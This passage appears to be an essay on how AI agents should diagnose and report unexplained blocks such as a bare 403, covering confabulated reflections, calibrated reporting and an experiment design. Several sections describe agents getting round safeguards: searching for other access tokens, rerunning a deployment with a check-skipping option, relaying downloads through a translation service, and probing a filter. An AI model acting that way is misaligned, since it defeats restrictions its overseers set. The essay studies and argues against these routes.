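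A correct diagnosis can cause similar trouble once it is out of date. The note "our filter blocks data.example.org" becomes false when an administrator allows the site, and it may never have been true for an agent on a different network. Chen and colleagues argue that harmless stored information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it outside the conditions where it was valid. Recording the date, the network and the exact response in the note would help the agent judge whether the diagnosis still applied.

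Most of the evidence about false memories comes from Reflexion, an agent design. After each failed attempt at a task, a Reflexion agent writes a short account of what went wrong, and its software adds this *reflection* to the prompt for the next attempt. The model does not change, so the agent can learn only through its reflections.

Dixit and colleagues examined existing logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo attempting 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with up to 15 attempts at each. The agent needed at least one reflection in 50 of these tasks. In 16 of the 50, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones.

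The agent wrote 121 reflections in those 16 tasks, and none named the task's object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation displayed the correct task before every attempt.

Dixit and colleagues call this *memory confabulation*. They measured false accounts of the task rather than invented causes of failure. They acknowledge that a reflection could name the mug and still give the wrong reason for the failure. A reflection could also give the right reason without mentioning the mug.

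To test whether the false memories did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. This clearly helped in only two tasks, which had taken seven and eight attempts with memory and now took one each. In the other 14, the agent failed ten times in a row, and the researchers conclude that these tasks were too hard for the model.

That conclusion is doubtful because the paper's figures conflict. According to the text, the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but a table lists ten of the 14 supposedly hard ones as solved in ten or fewer. If the table is right, either the agent did better on those tasks with its flawed memory than with no memory, or the new runs differed from the old ones in some other way.

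Dixit and colleagues also tried to correct the reflections. A program searched the record of each attempt for repeated actions and actions for which the simulation had returned "Nothing happens," then listed these failures in the prompt for the next reflection. With this list, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average share of near-copies fell from 64% to 10%. But the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, one more than it had without memory.

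The new prompt gave agents evidence instead of asking them to diagnose themselves, but it also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects. Those additions could explain much of the rise from 0% to 86%. The problem may also be largely confined to old models. With the original method, the newer GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, but it solved only two of the 16 tasks, and on average 53% of its reflections were near-copies.

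### Why pass-or-fail feedback may invite false causes

Dixit and colleagues suggest that agents write false diagnoses because the feedback contains too little information. If an agent learns only that it failed, it doesn't know which of its steps went wrong. The reflection prompt requires a diagnosis anyway, so the model writes one that sounds plausible. A failed software test gives much better evidence, because it shows which input produced the wrong result.

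An opaque refusal falls between these two cases because it shows which action failed but not why. ALFWorld's "Nothing happens" does the same, and Dixit and colleagues propose that the simulation should explain this response.

To support their hypothesis, they compared four kinds of task. They classed the agent's memory as stuck in 82% of online shopping tasks, 46% of multi-step questions and 32% of household tasks, all of which gave pass-or-fail feedback. The figure was 17% for programming problems, where the agent saw the results of software tests. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the tasks differ in many other ways. The 46% is also measured differently, as the share of questions the agent never answered correctly, whether or not its reflections were repetitive.

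The program that listed failed actions only repeated responses the agent had already received. It did not make the simulation's feedback any richer, so it does not test the hypothesis either. A fairer test would keep the tasks the same and change only how fully the feedback explained each failure.

In the shopping tasks, 121 of 218 reflections from stuck memories described a mistake, such as clicking the wrong item, but gave no reason for it. Dixit and colleagues count these as another form of confabulation, but the reflections are closer to honest reports because they don't claim a cause that the agent couldn't know. They were probably still little help on the next attempt.

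### Damaged records and misplaced blame

A false diagnosis can also come from a faulty record of what happened. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, tested agents that turn records of past tasks into written skills for later ones. In one condition, the agent worked normally and received its score. The software then deleted about a quarter of the text of the agent's messages and tool outputs from the record, in blocks of 32 characters, without marking the gaps. The agent had to learn from what remained.

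In one case study, the model that reviewed a damaged record blamed the garbled text for the failure and stored a rule about distrusting tool output. The diagnosis had some basis, since the text the model saw was garbled, but the tool's output had been intact when the agent used it, and the damage came later. The stored rule could make the agent doubt good data in later tasks.

A single case can't show how often this happens. Yu and colleagues tested three learning methods and two models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on new tasks. Agents that learned from damaged records scored 4.5% lower on average than agents that learned from intact ones. Learning from intact records had raised scores by only 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points, so the damage removed about two-thirds of the benefit. Some of this loss probably came from useful steps missing from the records rather than from false diagnoses.

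In another condition, the software sometimes attached a task's result to the record of a different attempt, which can happen in real systems when feedback arrives late. If a successful attempt is marked as a failure, the model has to explain a failure that never happened, so any cause it gives will be false. The average loss was 4.4%, almost as large as with damaged text. Yet in the spreadsheet tasks where Yu and colleagues counted the mismatches, only 21% of the records were affected for one method and 15% for another.

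### Leaving the cause open

Designers can reduce the risk that an agent stores a false cause by allowing it to store none. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for a food-delivery company that learns from its own failed conversations. A separate frontier model confirms that a conversation went wrong, then tries to identify which part of the system was responsible: the agent's model, its written instructions, its tools and surrounding software, the judge that found the failure, or the infrastructure.

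Where possible, the system replays the conversation, changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If the failure disappears when only a tool is changed, for example, that tool is the likely cause. When the replays can't isolate a cause, the case keeps a "multi-cause or unknown label".

The agent's model learns only from failures that the system traces to the model. The system sends faults in other parts to the people who maintain those parts. Jiang and colleagues argue that the model might otherwise learn to work around a broken tool. The people who could repair the tool might then never hear about the fault, as with the hospital database.

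The system also limits what a correction can include. In one example, a tool had reported only that an order was "not picked up", but the agent told the customer the restaurant was still preparing the food. The corrected reply can drop the unsupported claim, but it cannot add an order status the agent learned only later.

Over five rounds of learning, the share of conversations with confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The unknown label may have had little to do with this drop. Jiang and colleagues compared different ways of training the model on its corrected failures, but they did not compare the system with and without the label.

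Giving a model permission to leave the cause open may not be enough, because models don't always use that option. *AECG* (2026) includes a prompt that tells two independent judges to consider competing explanations, such as a tool or environment fault, and lets them abstain. But in *Audit Without Verification* (2026), models working in a chain reported defects and could either name the link where a defect had entered or leave that field blank, and they left it blank in only 0.2% to 0.3% of reports. When the defect was a missing document, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link 95% of the time, almost regardless of where the defect had entered.

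CARE assigns its unknown label based on the results of replays, so the label depends less on whether a model reports uncertainty. But replays require control over every part of the system, and an agent behind a company's proxy can't remove the proxy to see whether its download would succeed. The company's network administrator could send the same request without going through the proxy, and if the file arrived, the agent could replace its guess with a confirmed cause.

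## What should an agent say and do when it cannot know the reason?

The agent in the running example can't confirm why its download failed until someone with access to the proxy checks it, but it still has to report the failure to the user. A useful report of a blocked action includes what the agent tried and what came back, which causes are likely and how likely they are, and who or what could confirm the cause. The agent also has to decide what to do next, and basing that decision on the most probable cause can be a mistake.

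### A good and a bad report

The table compares two illustrative reports on the refused sales table, part by part.

| Part | Good report | Bad report |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "At 10:42 I tried to download sales.csv from data.example.org. I got a 403 error with no explanation, so I don't have a row count." | "I was unable to access the sales table." |
| Likely causes | "The most likely cause is a filter on your company's network (about 70%). The data site may also have refused the request, or the access key may have expired." | "Your company's firewall blocks this site for security reasons." |
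| Who could settle it | "Your IT help desk can check whether the network allows the site. If it does, the site's owner can check the key. I haven't tried another way of getting the file." | "Please ask IT to unblock it." |

The bad report's opening line doesn't make clear that the agent sent a request, since a model that had declined the task might write the same words. The good report includes the time, the address and the error code, which are true whatever the cause and which an administrator can match to an entry in the proxy's log.

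The bad report is partly right about the cause, because the company's filter did stop the download. But the agent had only a 71% probability to support that claim, and no evidence for "security reasons".

Both reports send the user to the IT department, so if the guess is correct, both users get much the same result. But if IT replies that the network already allows the site, the user with the good report knows to contact the site's owner next, while the other user has no next step and may suspect that IT is mistaken. In the bad report, the agent also asks for a network change before anyone has confirmed that the network is at fault.

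An agent that knows too little about the company's network to justify the 70% estimate could list the causes in order of likelihood. If the server's response does state a reason, the agent should attribute it to the server and not vouch for it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a similar example. A user asks the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki, and the page contains directions to disable two-factor authentication. In the recommended reply, the model describes what it found, says this "could indicate the page has been compromised", and asks the user to confirm the instructions before it changes anything. The reply gives no probability, but it separates what the model observed from what it inferred and leaves the decision to the user.

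### When to stop at a probable malfunction

Suppose the agent thinks the 403 probably came from a badly configured proxy. The company allows a public translation service that fetches web pages and passes on their contents, so the agent could use it to get the sales table. This would save time if the refusal was a malfunction, but it would bypass a real restriction if it wasn't.

Let p be the probability that the restriction is real, H the harm from crossing a real restriction, and D the harm from a delay. In the simplest version, working around a malfunction does no harm, and neither does stopping at a real restriction, because the agent shouldn't have continued anyway.

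| | Real restriction | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| **Go round the block** | H | 0 |
| **Stop** | 0 | D |

The agent can then compare the expected costs:

```
Going round the block:  p × H
Stopping:               (1 − p) × D

Stop if p × H > (1 − p) × D, that is, if p > D / (D + H)
```

If D is 1 and H is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. An agent that is 97% sure the block is a malfunction should therefore still stop. Stopping also delays the user when the restriction is real, but counting D in both cases only raises the threshold to D/H, which is exactly 2% here.

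The refused download is well above this threshold, since the allowed list alone has a probability of 71%. Even at the small firm with almost no filtering, where the correct probability was about 5%, the agent should stop if H is 50. Going around the block would make sense only if the agent believed H was less than 19 times D, and this calculation leaves out the chance that the data site itself refused the request on purpose.

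The agent doesn't need to know whether the company deliberately blocked this site or blocks every site it hasn't reviewed. Repeated refusals can't show which is true, but the company has restricted the site either way, so both possibilities count towards p.

The same reasoning applies when most blocks are mistakes. Anthropic reports that the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, 10 would be dangerous, and the classifier would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. An agent that knew only these rates would be right to think that any given block was probably a false alarm. But about 8 of the 48 blocks, or 17%, would be justified, which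 is far more than 2%.

In practice, an agent will rarely know H, because the harm may fall on people it knows nothing about, such as a client whose contract requires the filter. Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. With a 2% threshold, the decision depends on whether the chance of a real restriction is 1% or 3%, and an agent can't tell those apart if it has only guessed how often unlisted causes occur. Where the possible harm is large, a fixed rule against working around blocks is safer than calculating afresh each time.

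OpenAI took this approach in the 2025 edition of its Model Spec. The model and the user agree on a scope that covers what the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The model may not act outside the scope without approval, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. It must also treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if it thinks it is in a simulation or a test. Without that rule, an agent that found a bare 403 suspicious could decide it was being tested, set H to zero and carry on.

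### Would such an agent stop at every glitch?

A 2% threshold seems unworkable at first because networks fail often, and an agent can seldom be 98% sure that an unexplained failure wasn't deliberate. Few people would use an agent that gave up each time.

But the 2% threshold applies to bypassing the block, and the agent usually has much safer options. If it repeats the same request by the same route, a real restriction can block it again. If the most harm a retry could do is 0.1 and the delay it might save is still 1, the threshold rises to 91%. An agent that is 71% sure of a filter could reasonably try once more, although the retry probably won't work.

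Repeated attempts can lock an account, overload a struggling server or set off a security alarm. Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code stops the model and brings in a person after three denials in a row or 20 in total. Until then, the agent is supposed to look for a safer approach, so it usually has to retry only once after a mistaken block.

Reading the documentation is also low-risk, and might reveal, for example, a download quota that the agent hadn't considered. The agent could also look for an approved alternative, such as a copy of the sales table in a company database that it already has permission to use. The translation service would supply the same rows, but the company has given the agent access to the database for this kind of work. A copy on another public website is less clearly acceptable, because if the data site reserves the table for paying customers, downloading it elsewhere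 may get round that restriction.

If none of these steps works, the agent can ask a person and continue with the rest of the task. The delay then causes less loss, so stopping is easier to justify. If D falls from 1 to 0.2, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.4%. The delay causes more loss if the agent is working overnight and nobody will read its question until morning. With D at 20 and H at 50, the threshold is 29%, which the refused download still exceeds. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, the process ends if it reaches the limit on denials. The final report is especially important in such a case because nobody can question the agent while it works.

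The evidence so far doesn't suggest that agents stop too readily. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, the strictest restrictions barely increased the share of runs that ended early.

### When looking for the cause is itself improper

Investigating can help an agent give a better diagnosis, but some investigations do what the barrier may exist to prevent. The table gives a reasonable division between acceptable and unacceptable investigations for the refused download, assuming that the agent has no special instructions.

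| Step | What it could reveal | Acceptable without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the download once after a pause | Whether the fault was temporary | Yes |
| Read the data site's public status page | Whether the site has an outage | Yes |
| Read the tool's documentation or the company's network policy | Whether there is a quota or an allowed list | Yes |
| Fetch exchange rates that the task needs from another site | Whether other sites are out of reach too | Yes |
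| Request dozens of sites that the task doesn't need | Which sites the filter allows | No |
| Try other access keys stored on the machine | Whether the agent's own key is at fault | No |
| Connect without using the proxy | Whether the proxy refused the request | No |

A good way to judge a diagnostic step is to imagine that the restriction is real and the step succeeds. Loading the status page would give the agent information without bypassing anything. But a successful direct connection would bypass the filter before the agent learned that the filter was the cause, so the agent should leave that check to the network administrator, who has authority over the proxy.

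Trying other credentials fails the test in a similar way. Anthropic describes an incident in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. One of them might have worked, which would have suggested that the original credential was the problem. But someone may have issued those tokens for a different purpose, so Anthropic designed its classifier to block such searches. In another incident, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. A successful rerun might have shown that only the check was blocking the deployment, but it would also have deployed something unverified.

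Requesting dozens of unnecessary sites is harder to judge, because no single request does any harm. The filter would refuse the sites that the company doesn't allow, and the agent would accept each refusal. But the agent would end up with a record of what the filter blocks and allows, which is useful to anyone who wants to evade it. Security staff who saw the requests in a log could easily mistake them for the start of an attack.

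The agent may contact the exchange-rate site, even though that request also reveals something about the filter and looks exactly like a probe, because the task limits how many such requests it makes and which sites it contacts. An agent that is testing the barrier chooses sites for what a refusal would reveal and has no natural place to stop. An agent can use evidence it comes across while doing its job without setting out to collect more.

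An agent shouldn't necessarily read everything it can. In auto mode, the classifier doesn't check Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and searching files, because they can't change anything. If an agent noticed that it could open the proxy's configuration file, the permission system might not stop it, and it would have to judge for itself whether anyone had meant it to look. It could mention the file to the user and ask before opening it, which would take little effort.

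The agent also has to ask the right person. A user can agree to wait longer or spend more money, but an ordinary employee can't waive a restriction that belongs to the company's network team or to the data site's owner. If the user replies "just get round it", the agent still doesn't know whether the people responsible for the filter would agree.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

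The two companies' published rules cover what a blocked agent should do in more detail than how it should explain the block. When Claude Code's classifier denies an action, the software sends the agent the reason and an instruction to treat the boundary in good faith, which Anthropic explains as finding a safer path and not trying to work around the block. Anthropic's account of the system doesn't cover what the agent should tell its user. The reason and instruction come with the classifier's denial, so an agent that receives an empty 403 from a company's proxy gets neither.

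OpenAI's 2025 edition more directly addresses what the model should report. If the model can't carry out an instruction, it should state this explicitly and then attempt the remaining instructions. If it can't finish a task within the agreed scope, it should notify the user and seek approval for a broader one. Both rules require the model to admit that something has gone wrong, but neither explains how to describe a cause it can't see.

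The 2025 edition also gave tool messages no authority by default, so if a refusal includes the text "run this command to sign in again", the model should treat the suggestion as information, not as an order. The model still can't disregard the refusal, because OpenAI asked it to consider the likely preferences of developers and third parties, and a filter is good evidence of what the people who installed it want.

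OpenAI replaced this edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Opaque refusals are often such situations. The new edition rests on five values, including honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent that stated an invented cause as fact would violate that value even if no rule mentioned error messages.

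Other parts of the new edition resemble the three-part report. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), models should make errors and risks visible and distinguish what a user said from what they inferred. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, they should state their assumption or ask. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. The distinction between statements and inferences concerns what a model knows about its user, but it would work just as well for separating a server's response from what the agent concluded from it.

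Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, highlights a new note that the model should not get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. This seems to rule out using the translation service or asking a second agent on a different network to fetch the file. OpenAI also now lets users override its rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference because users could already agree to particular side effects.

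Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model won't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details are arguably one such example, because almost anyone would ask before paying. A bare 403 that is probably a malfunction but might be a deliberate restriction would be more instructive. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Neither approach guarantees good behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

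### Do users want to hear about the uncertainty?

A user who asked for a row count may have little patience for reading about proxies and credentials. People usually want to know what is wrong and how to fix it, and an agent that lists its doubts can seem to be avoiding responsibility.

An agent should lead with its best guess and keep the rest short. One sentence can cover the failure, its likely cause, and who can check: "The download failed with an unexplained 403, probably because of your company's network filter, and IT can check." The agent can also leave out distinctions that wouldn't change what the user does, such as whether a default rule or a deliberate block stopped the download, if the same help desk handles both. It should mention an expired key as a possible cause, because someone else would have to fix that.

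People will probably also stop reading caveats if every failure report contains one. Something similar seems to happen with permission requests. Claude Code users accept 93% of the requests they see, and Anthropic describes an "approval fatigue" in which people gradually stop paying close attention. OpenAI likewise warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. Neither company was studying statements of uncertainty, though, and Claude Code users may have accepted so many requests partly because most of them were fine.

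This is a good argument against using the same caveat everywhere, but a much weaker one against calibrated reports, because a calibrated agent is often confident. After a second unrelated site refused it, the agent in the running example could say that a network filter was almost certainly responsible. If a server returned a message that the key had expired yesterday, the agent could pass that on with almost no qualification. Users would then see "I don't know which of these it is" only when the agent didn't know, so they would have more reason to notice it.

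### Should operators give agents reasons?

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if systems gave a reason whenever they blocked an action, but operators, the organisations that deploy agents and the systems around them, can have good grounds for withholding it. A reason may reveal a secret, such as a fraud investigation into the account that an agent tried to open. It may also help an attacker. Instructions hidden in a web page can take control of an agent, which could then use the explanation for each denial to improve its next attempt.

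An accurate explanation of a block can lead even a well-meaning agent to look for a workaround. An agent told only that its request to a data site failed may give up on the site, while one told "this domain is not on the allowed list" may look for a listed domain that can relay the file.

On the other hand, an agent that knows why it was stopped can choose a better alternative and has less need to guess. Its user can go directly to the person who can fix the problem, and can challenge a mistaken block. A person who is wrongly refused and gets only a bare denial may not even know there is a decision to challenge.

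Claude Code's auto mode shows how an operator can give reasons and still limit the risks. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's own messages, so the agent can't use them to argue for a different decision. The cap on denials limits how much an agent can learn by trial and error. Anthropic didn't compare this arrangement with one that withheld reasons, so the benefit of the explanations themselves is uncertain.

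The right amount of detail depends on the reason for the block. Telling an agent that its key has expired reveals little that an attacker could use, but listing the patterns that trigger a fraud check could help an attacker evade it. In sensitive cases, the operator can give the full reason to an administrator and send the agent only a "reason withheld" code.

An operator may keep a reason secret, but it may not have the agent make up a different one. OpenAI gives the example of a shop that instructs the model not to bring up competitors or their products. When a customer asks to buy a competitor's product, OpenAI recommends the reply "No, but I can tell you more about our similar products". This reply doesn't reveal the instruction, and nothing in it is false. Rodríguez and colleagues' banking agent could also have kept its employer's rules secret by saying, "I can't show you the bill in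 this chat, and I can't go into the reasons, but a branch can help you."

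## How would calibration about causes be measured?

Checking an agent's guesses about hidden causes requires knowing the actual causes, and in ordinary use the reason for a failed download may never be discovered. An experimenter can know the causes by using *fault injection*, which means causing failures on purpose. If the experimenter breaks the download in several ways, at rates fixed in advance, and makes the failures look identical to the agent, the rates determine the correct probability of each cause. No published study appears to have run this experiment, but several contain parts of it.

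### A masked-cause experiment

The design below uses the sales table from the running example. The cause is the company's allowed list in 60% of runs, an expired access key in 30%, and a block by the data site's own server in 10%.

1. For each run, the experimenter draws a cause at random at these rates and sets up the fault.
2. The agent receives an ordinary task, such as counting the rows in the table, and requests the download.
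3. A layer between the tool and the agent replaces whatever comes back with the same bare 403, after the same delay.
4. The agent writes its usual message to the user.
5. The experimenter copies the conversation as it stood just after the refusal. In the copy, the agent must give a probability for each of the three causes and for "something else", adding up to 100%.
6. The experimenter scores the probabilities and the message separately.

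The copy in step 5 keeps the two measurements separate, because an agent that had just filled in a list of probabilities would probably write a more careful message than usual. In the simplest version, the agent gets no more tool calls after the refusal. If it could retry the download or read a status page, each result would be new evidence, and the experimenter would have to work out a different correct answer for each run.

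Apart from the message, no difference between an agent's tasks should reveal the cause. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested whether models can tell when an investigation has enough evidence to name a cause, using official reports on accidents and vehicle defects. Most reports from two US agencies left the cause undetermined, while most from four other safety boards named one. A rule that looked only at where a case came from reached a balanced accuracy of 83.0% (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of case). An agent in the download experiment could exploit a similar pattern if, for example, keys expired only in tasks about sales tables.

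The experimenter should also record whether each planned fault took effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Those runs contain no refusal for the agent to explain, so the experimenter should exclude them when scoring explanations.

### What the agent must know first

All three causes produce the same 403, so the agent can't use the message to tell them apart, and the posterior equals the injection rates of 60%, 30% and 10%. These rates are a fair target only if the agent can learn them.

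The experimenter could state the rates in the prompt, along with the list of causes and the fact that all three produce an identical message. This makes the target exact. The experimenter could instead show the agent a record of earlier refusals whose causes an administrator had confirmed. This is closer to real work, but it changes the target slightly, because a short record is only rough evidence about the rates. With 20 refusals split 12, 6 and 2, a Bayesian who started with no preference among the possible rates would answer 57%, 30% and 13%. With 200 refusals in the same proportions, the answer would be within half a point of the true rates of 60%, 30% and 10%.

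An agent that gets neither the rates nor a record can rely only on expectations from its training. A poor score would then show only that those expectations differ from the rates the experimenter chose, and that choice is arbitrary, since the experimenter could just as easily have imitated the small firm with almost no filtering. These runs are still worth including because they show how often an agent states a cause as fact when it has the least reason to.

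The "something else" option needs a target too. If the prompt states that the three causes are the only ones, the target is zero. In a second version, the experimenter could replace the data site's block with a download quota, leave the quota off the list, and tell the agent that 10% of past refusals had an unlisted cause. "Something else" should then get 10%. Without information about unlisted causes, there is no exact target, for the reason Barnard gave, but an agent that gives "something else" zero probability is too sure of its list.

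Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran the closest existing test in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein and six possible laboratory tests. The prompt gave the model the starting probability of each class and the exact distributions behind the test results. After each result, the model stated a probability for every class, and the researchers compared its answer with the exact posterior.

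Without written reasoning, all five models tested gave answers far from the posterior, even though the prompt contained everything they needed. With reasoning, the newer models came very close to it, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, identified proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian investigator. In a harder version with no exact formula, models without a code tool sometimes reported the results of simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro got good approximations once it could run Python.

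Current reasoning models would therefore probably pass the download experiment when the prompt gives them the rates, since the arithmetic is much easier than in the protein worlds. That condition is mainly useful as a check. If an agent answers correctly when told the rates but badly when shown a record, it has trouble estimating rates from examples. If it gets the probabilities right but blames the firewall without qualification in its message to the user, the problem is its reporting. Filbry and colleagues didn't test reporting, because their models answered a direct question about probabilities and had no user to inform or failed action to explain.

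### Three ways to score the probabilities

A *scoring rule* turns an agent's probabilities and the true cause into a penalty. The rule is *proper* if an agent gets the lowest expected penalty by stating its real beliefs. Let pᵢ be the probability the agent gives to cause i, and let oᵢ be 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others.

```
Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + ... + (pₙ − oₙ)²

Log score   = −ln(probability given to the true cause)

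Expected calibration error
            = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers)
              × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|
```

This multi-class form of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2. Lower is better for all three measures. For the calibration error, the experimenter sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and checks how often the answers in each bin were right. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, computes this error using only the probability of the model's top answer, a common choice.

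The table applies the three measures to four answers, with the true rates at 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Agent's answer (filter / key / site) | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Calibration error, top cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 (correct) | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 60 / 10 / 30 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0 or 0.27 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.80 | infinite | 0.40 |

The Brier figures follow from a short formula, in which qᵢ is the correct probability of cause i:

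```
Expected Brier score = sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²  +  (1 − sum of qᵢ²)
```

The second part equals 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.54, whatever the agent answers. It reflects the uncertainty the experimenter built in. The first part is zero only if every pᵢ equals qᵢ, which is why the rule is proper. If the agent is certain that the filter was the cause, the first part is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.26.

Luck can easily hide this difference in a single run. An agent that is certain of the filter gets a perfect score of 0 in 60% of runs, while the agent with the correct probabilities scores 0.26 in those same runs. It takes about 25 runs before the average gap between them is twice its standard error, and more than 300 for a milder mistake, such as answering 70/20/10. In real incidents the correct posterior isn't known, but the experimenter knows it and can compute the first part of the formula directly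 from each answer, without averaging over many runs.

The log score is also proper, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the standard score for language models' sequences of text. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily. If the agent was certain that the filter was the cause, a single run with an expired key gives it an infinite penalty. Filbry and colleagues used a closely related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the expected log score minus its lowest achievable value. They kept it finite by setting a minimum probability of one in a million. With that minimum, the average penalty for certainty about the filter would be about 5.5, but this figure depends as much on the minimum as on the agent.

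Calibration error is the weakest of the three. The second answer in the table swaps the probabilities of the expired key and the data site's block, but its error is still zero because the top cause is right 60% of the time. A user who followed that answer would contact the site's owner about a block before checking the key, which is the wrong order. An answer that gives each of the three causes a probability of one third can also score zero if the experimenter breaks the tie at random, because a random pick is right a third of the time. Computing the error for each cause separately would reveal both mistakes.

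### Clues that should change the answer

An agent that answers 60/30/10 after every refusal is perfectly calibrated. In the runs described so far, this is also the right answer, because the agent has no other evidence. It becomes a problem when the agent does have other evidence, because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out, always quoting the base rate gives perfect calibration but no information about which predictions to trust.

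Suppose the agent's working folder sometimes contains a note that the access keys are due for renewal this week. The experimenter puts the note there in 80% of runs with an expired key and 10% of other runs, and tells the agent these rates. The probability that the key has expired, calculated with Bayes' rule, then depends on whether the note is there.

| Situation | Share of runs (%) | Allowed list (%) | Expired key (%) | Data site's block (%) |
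|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note present | 31 | 19 | 77 | 3 |
| Note absent | 69 | 78 | 9 | 13 |

An agent that updates correctly has an expected Brier score of 0.36. One that keeps reporting 60/30/10 stays at 0.54, even though its calibration error over all the runs is zero. An agent that updates when it sees the note, but not when the note is missing, scores 0.42. This mistake is easy to make because a missing note doesn't look like evidence.

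The *Brier skill score* is 1 minus the ratio of the agent's Brier score to that of an agent that only quotes base rates, so here correct updating scores about 0.33 and quoting base rates scores 0. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used it to check a common repair, adjusting a model's confidence after the fact to match its past accuracy. On one set of coding problems, this reduced the Brier score a lot, but the skill score stayed near zero because the adjusted numbers matched the average success rate and did little to separate good code from bad.

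*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, although anyone who knew the pattern could predict every failure. Checking calibration separately with and without the note addresses this problem in the download experiment. If an agent always gives the filter a 60% probability, this check shows that the estimate is far too high when the note is present, since the filter causes only 19% of those refusals.

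Some clues should not change the agent's answer. The experimenter could add a note about a change to the office's opening hours, equally often under each cause, and check whether the agent becomes more confident in any cause. Unwarranted confidence is a realistic worry because *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents with web search became more overconfident, while agents with a code interpreter became less overconfident. The paper's explanation is that search returns noisy material that inflates certainty, whereas running code gives a definite result. An agent diagnosing a refusal mostly has noisy material to work with, such as status pages and documentation.

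Bi, Wang and Ma built a good version of this control. They took cases in which the evidence did support a cause, removed the items supporting that conclusion, and compared the result with removing the same number of other items. Before further training, a nine-billion-parameter model named a cause less often when the supporting evidence was removed, but the drop was only 6 percentage points larger than in the control. The difference was 7 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger model, and 26 points for the small model after it was trained on investigations that cited their evidence. Without the control, the test couldn't have distinguished a model that responds to the loss of crucial evidence from one that names causes less often whenever it has less evidence of any kind.

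### Getting probabilities out of a model

The simplest method is to ask the agent to state its confidence as a number, but these numbers are often poor. In a prototype of *ARGUS* (2026), a system that investigates alerts in cloud software, the model's stated confidence was uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario. The developers replaced it with a label that a program computes from how many tool calls succeeded and how many other sources contributed. This label is consistent, but it measures how much evidence the agent gathered, not how probable the cause is.

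The experimenter's choice of question also affects what is measured. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates confidence, the probability that one particular answer is right, from uncertainty, the spread of a model's beliefs over all the answers. A single question about the filter measures only confidence. The user also needs the agent's probabilities for the other causes to decide whether to check the key or contact the data site next.

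Filbry and colleagues' results support asking about every cause in the same conversation. They checked three models for contradictory probabilities about future events, such as alternatives whose chances added up to more than 100%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the cases contained a contradiction for almost every model and type of error. When they asked the questions together in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

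Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, though, and asking about each cause separately may give more accurate ones. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) cites a study in which asking separately, then rescaling the answers to add up to 1, gave better estimates than asking jointly. Its own method has the model generate rival answers, asks for its confidence in each, and rescales. If an agent gave the filter 70%, the key 60% and the data site 50% in separate conversations, rescaling would turn these into 39%, 33% and 28%. The paper's rationale is that models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes when the topic is unfamiliar, and that rescaling partly corrects for this. The download experiment could include both ways of asking with little extra work.

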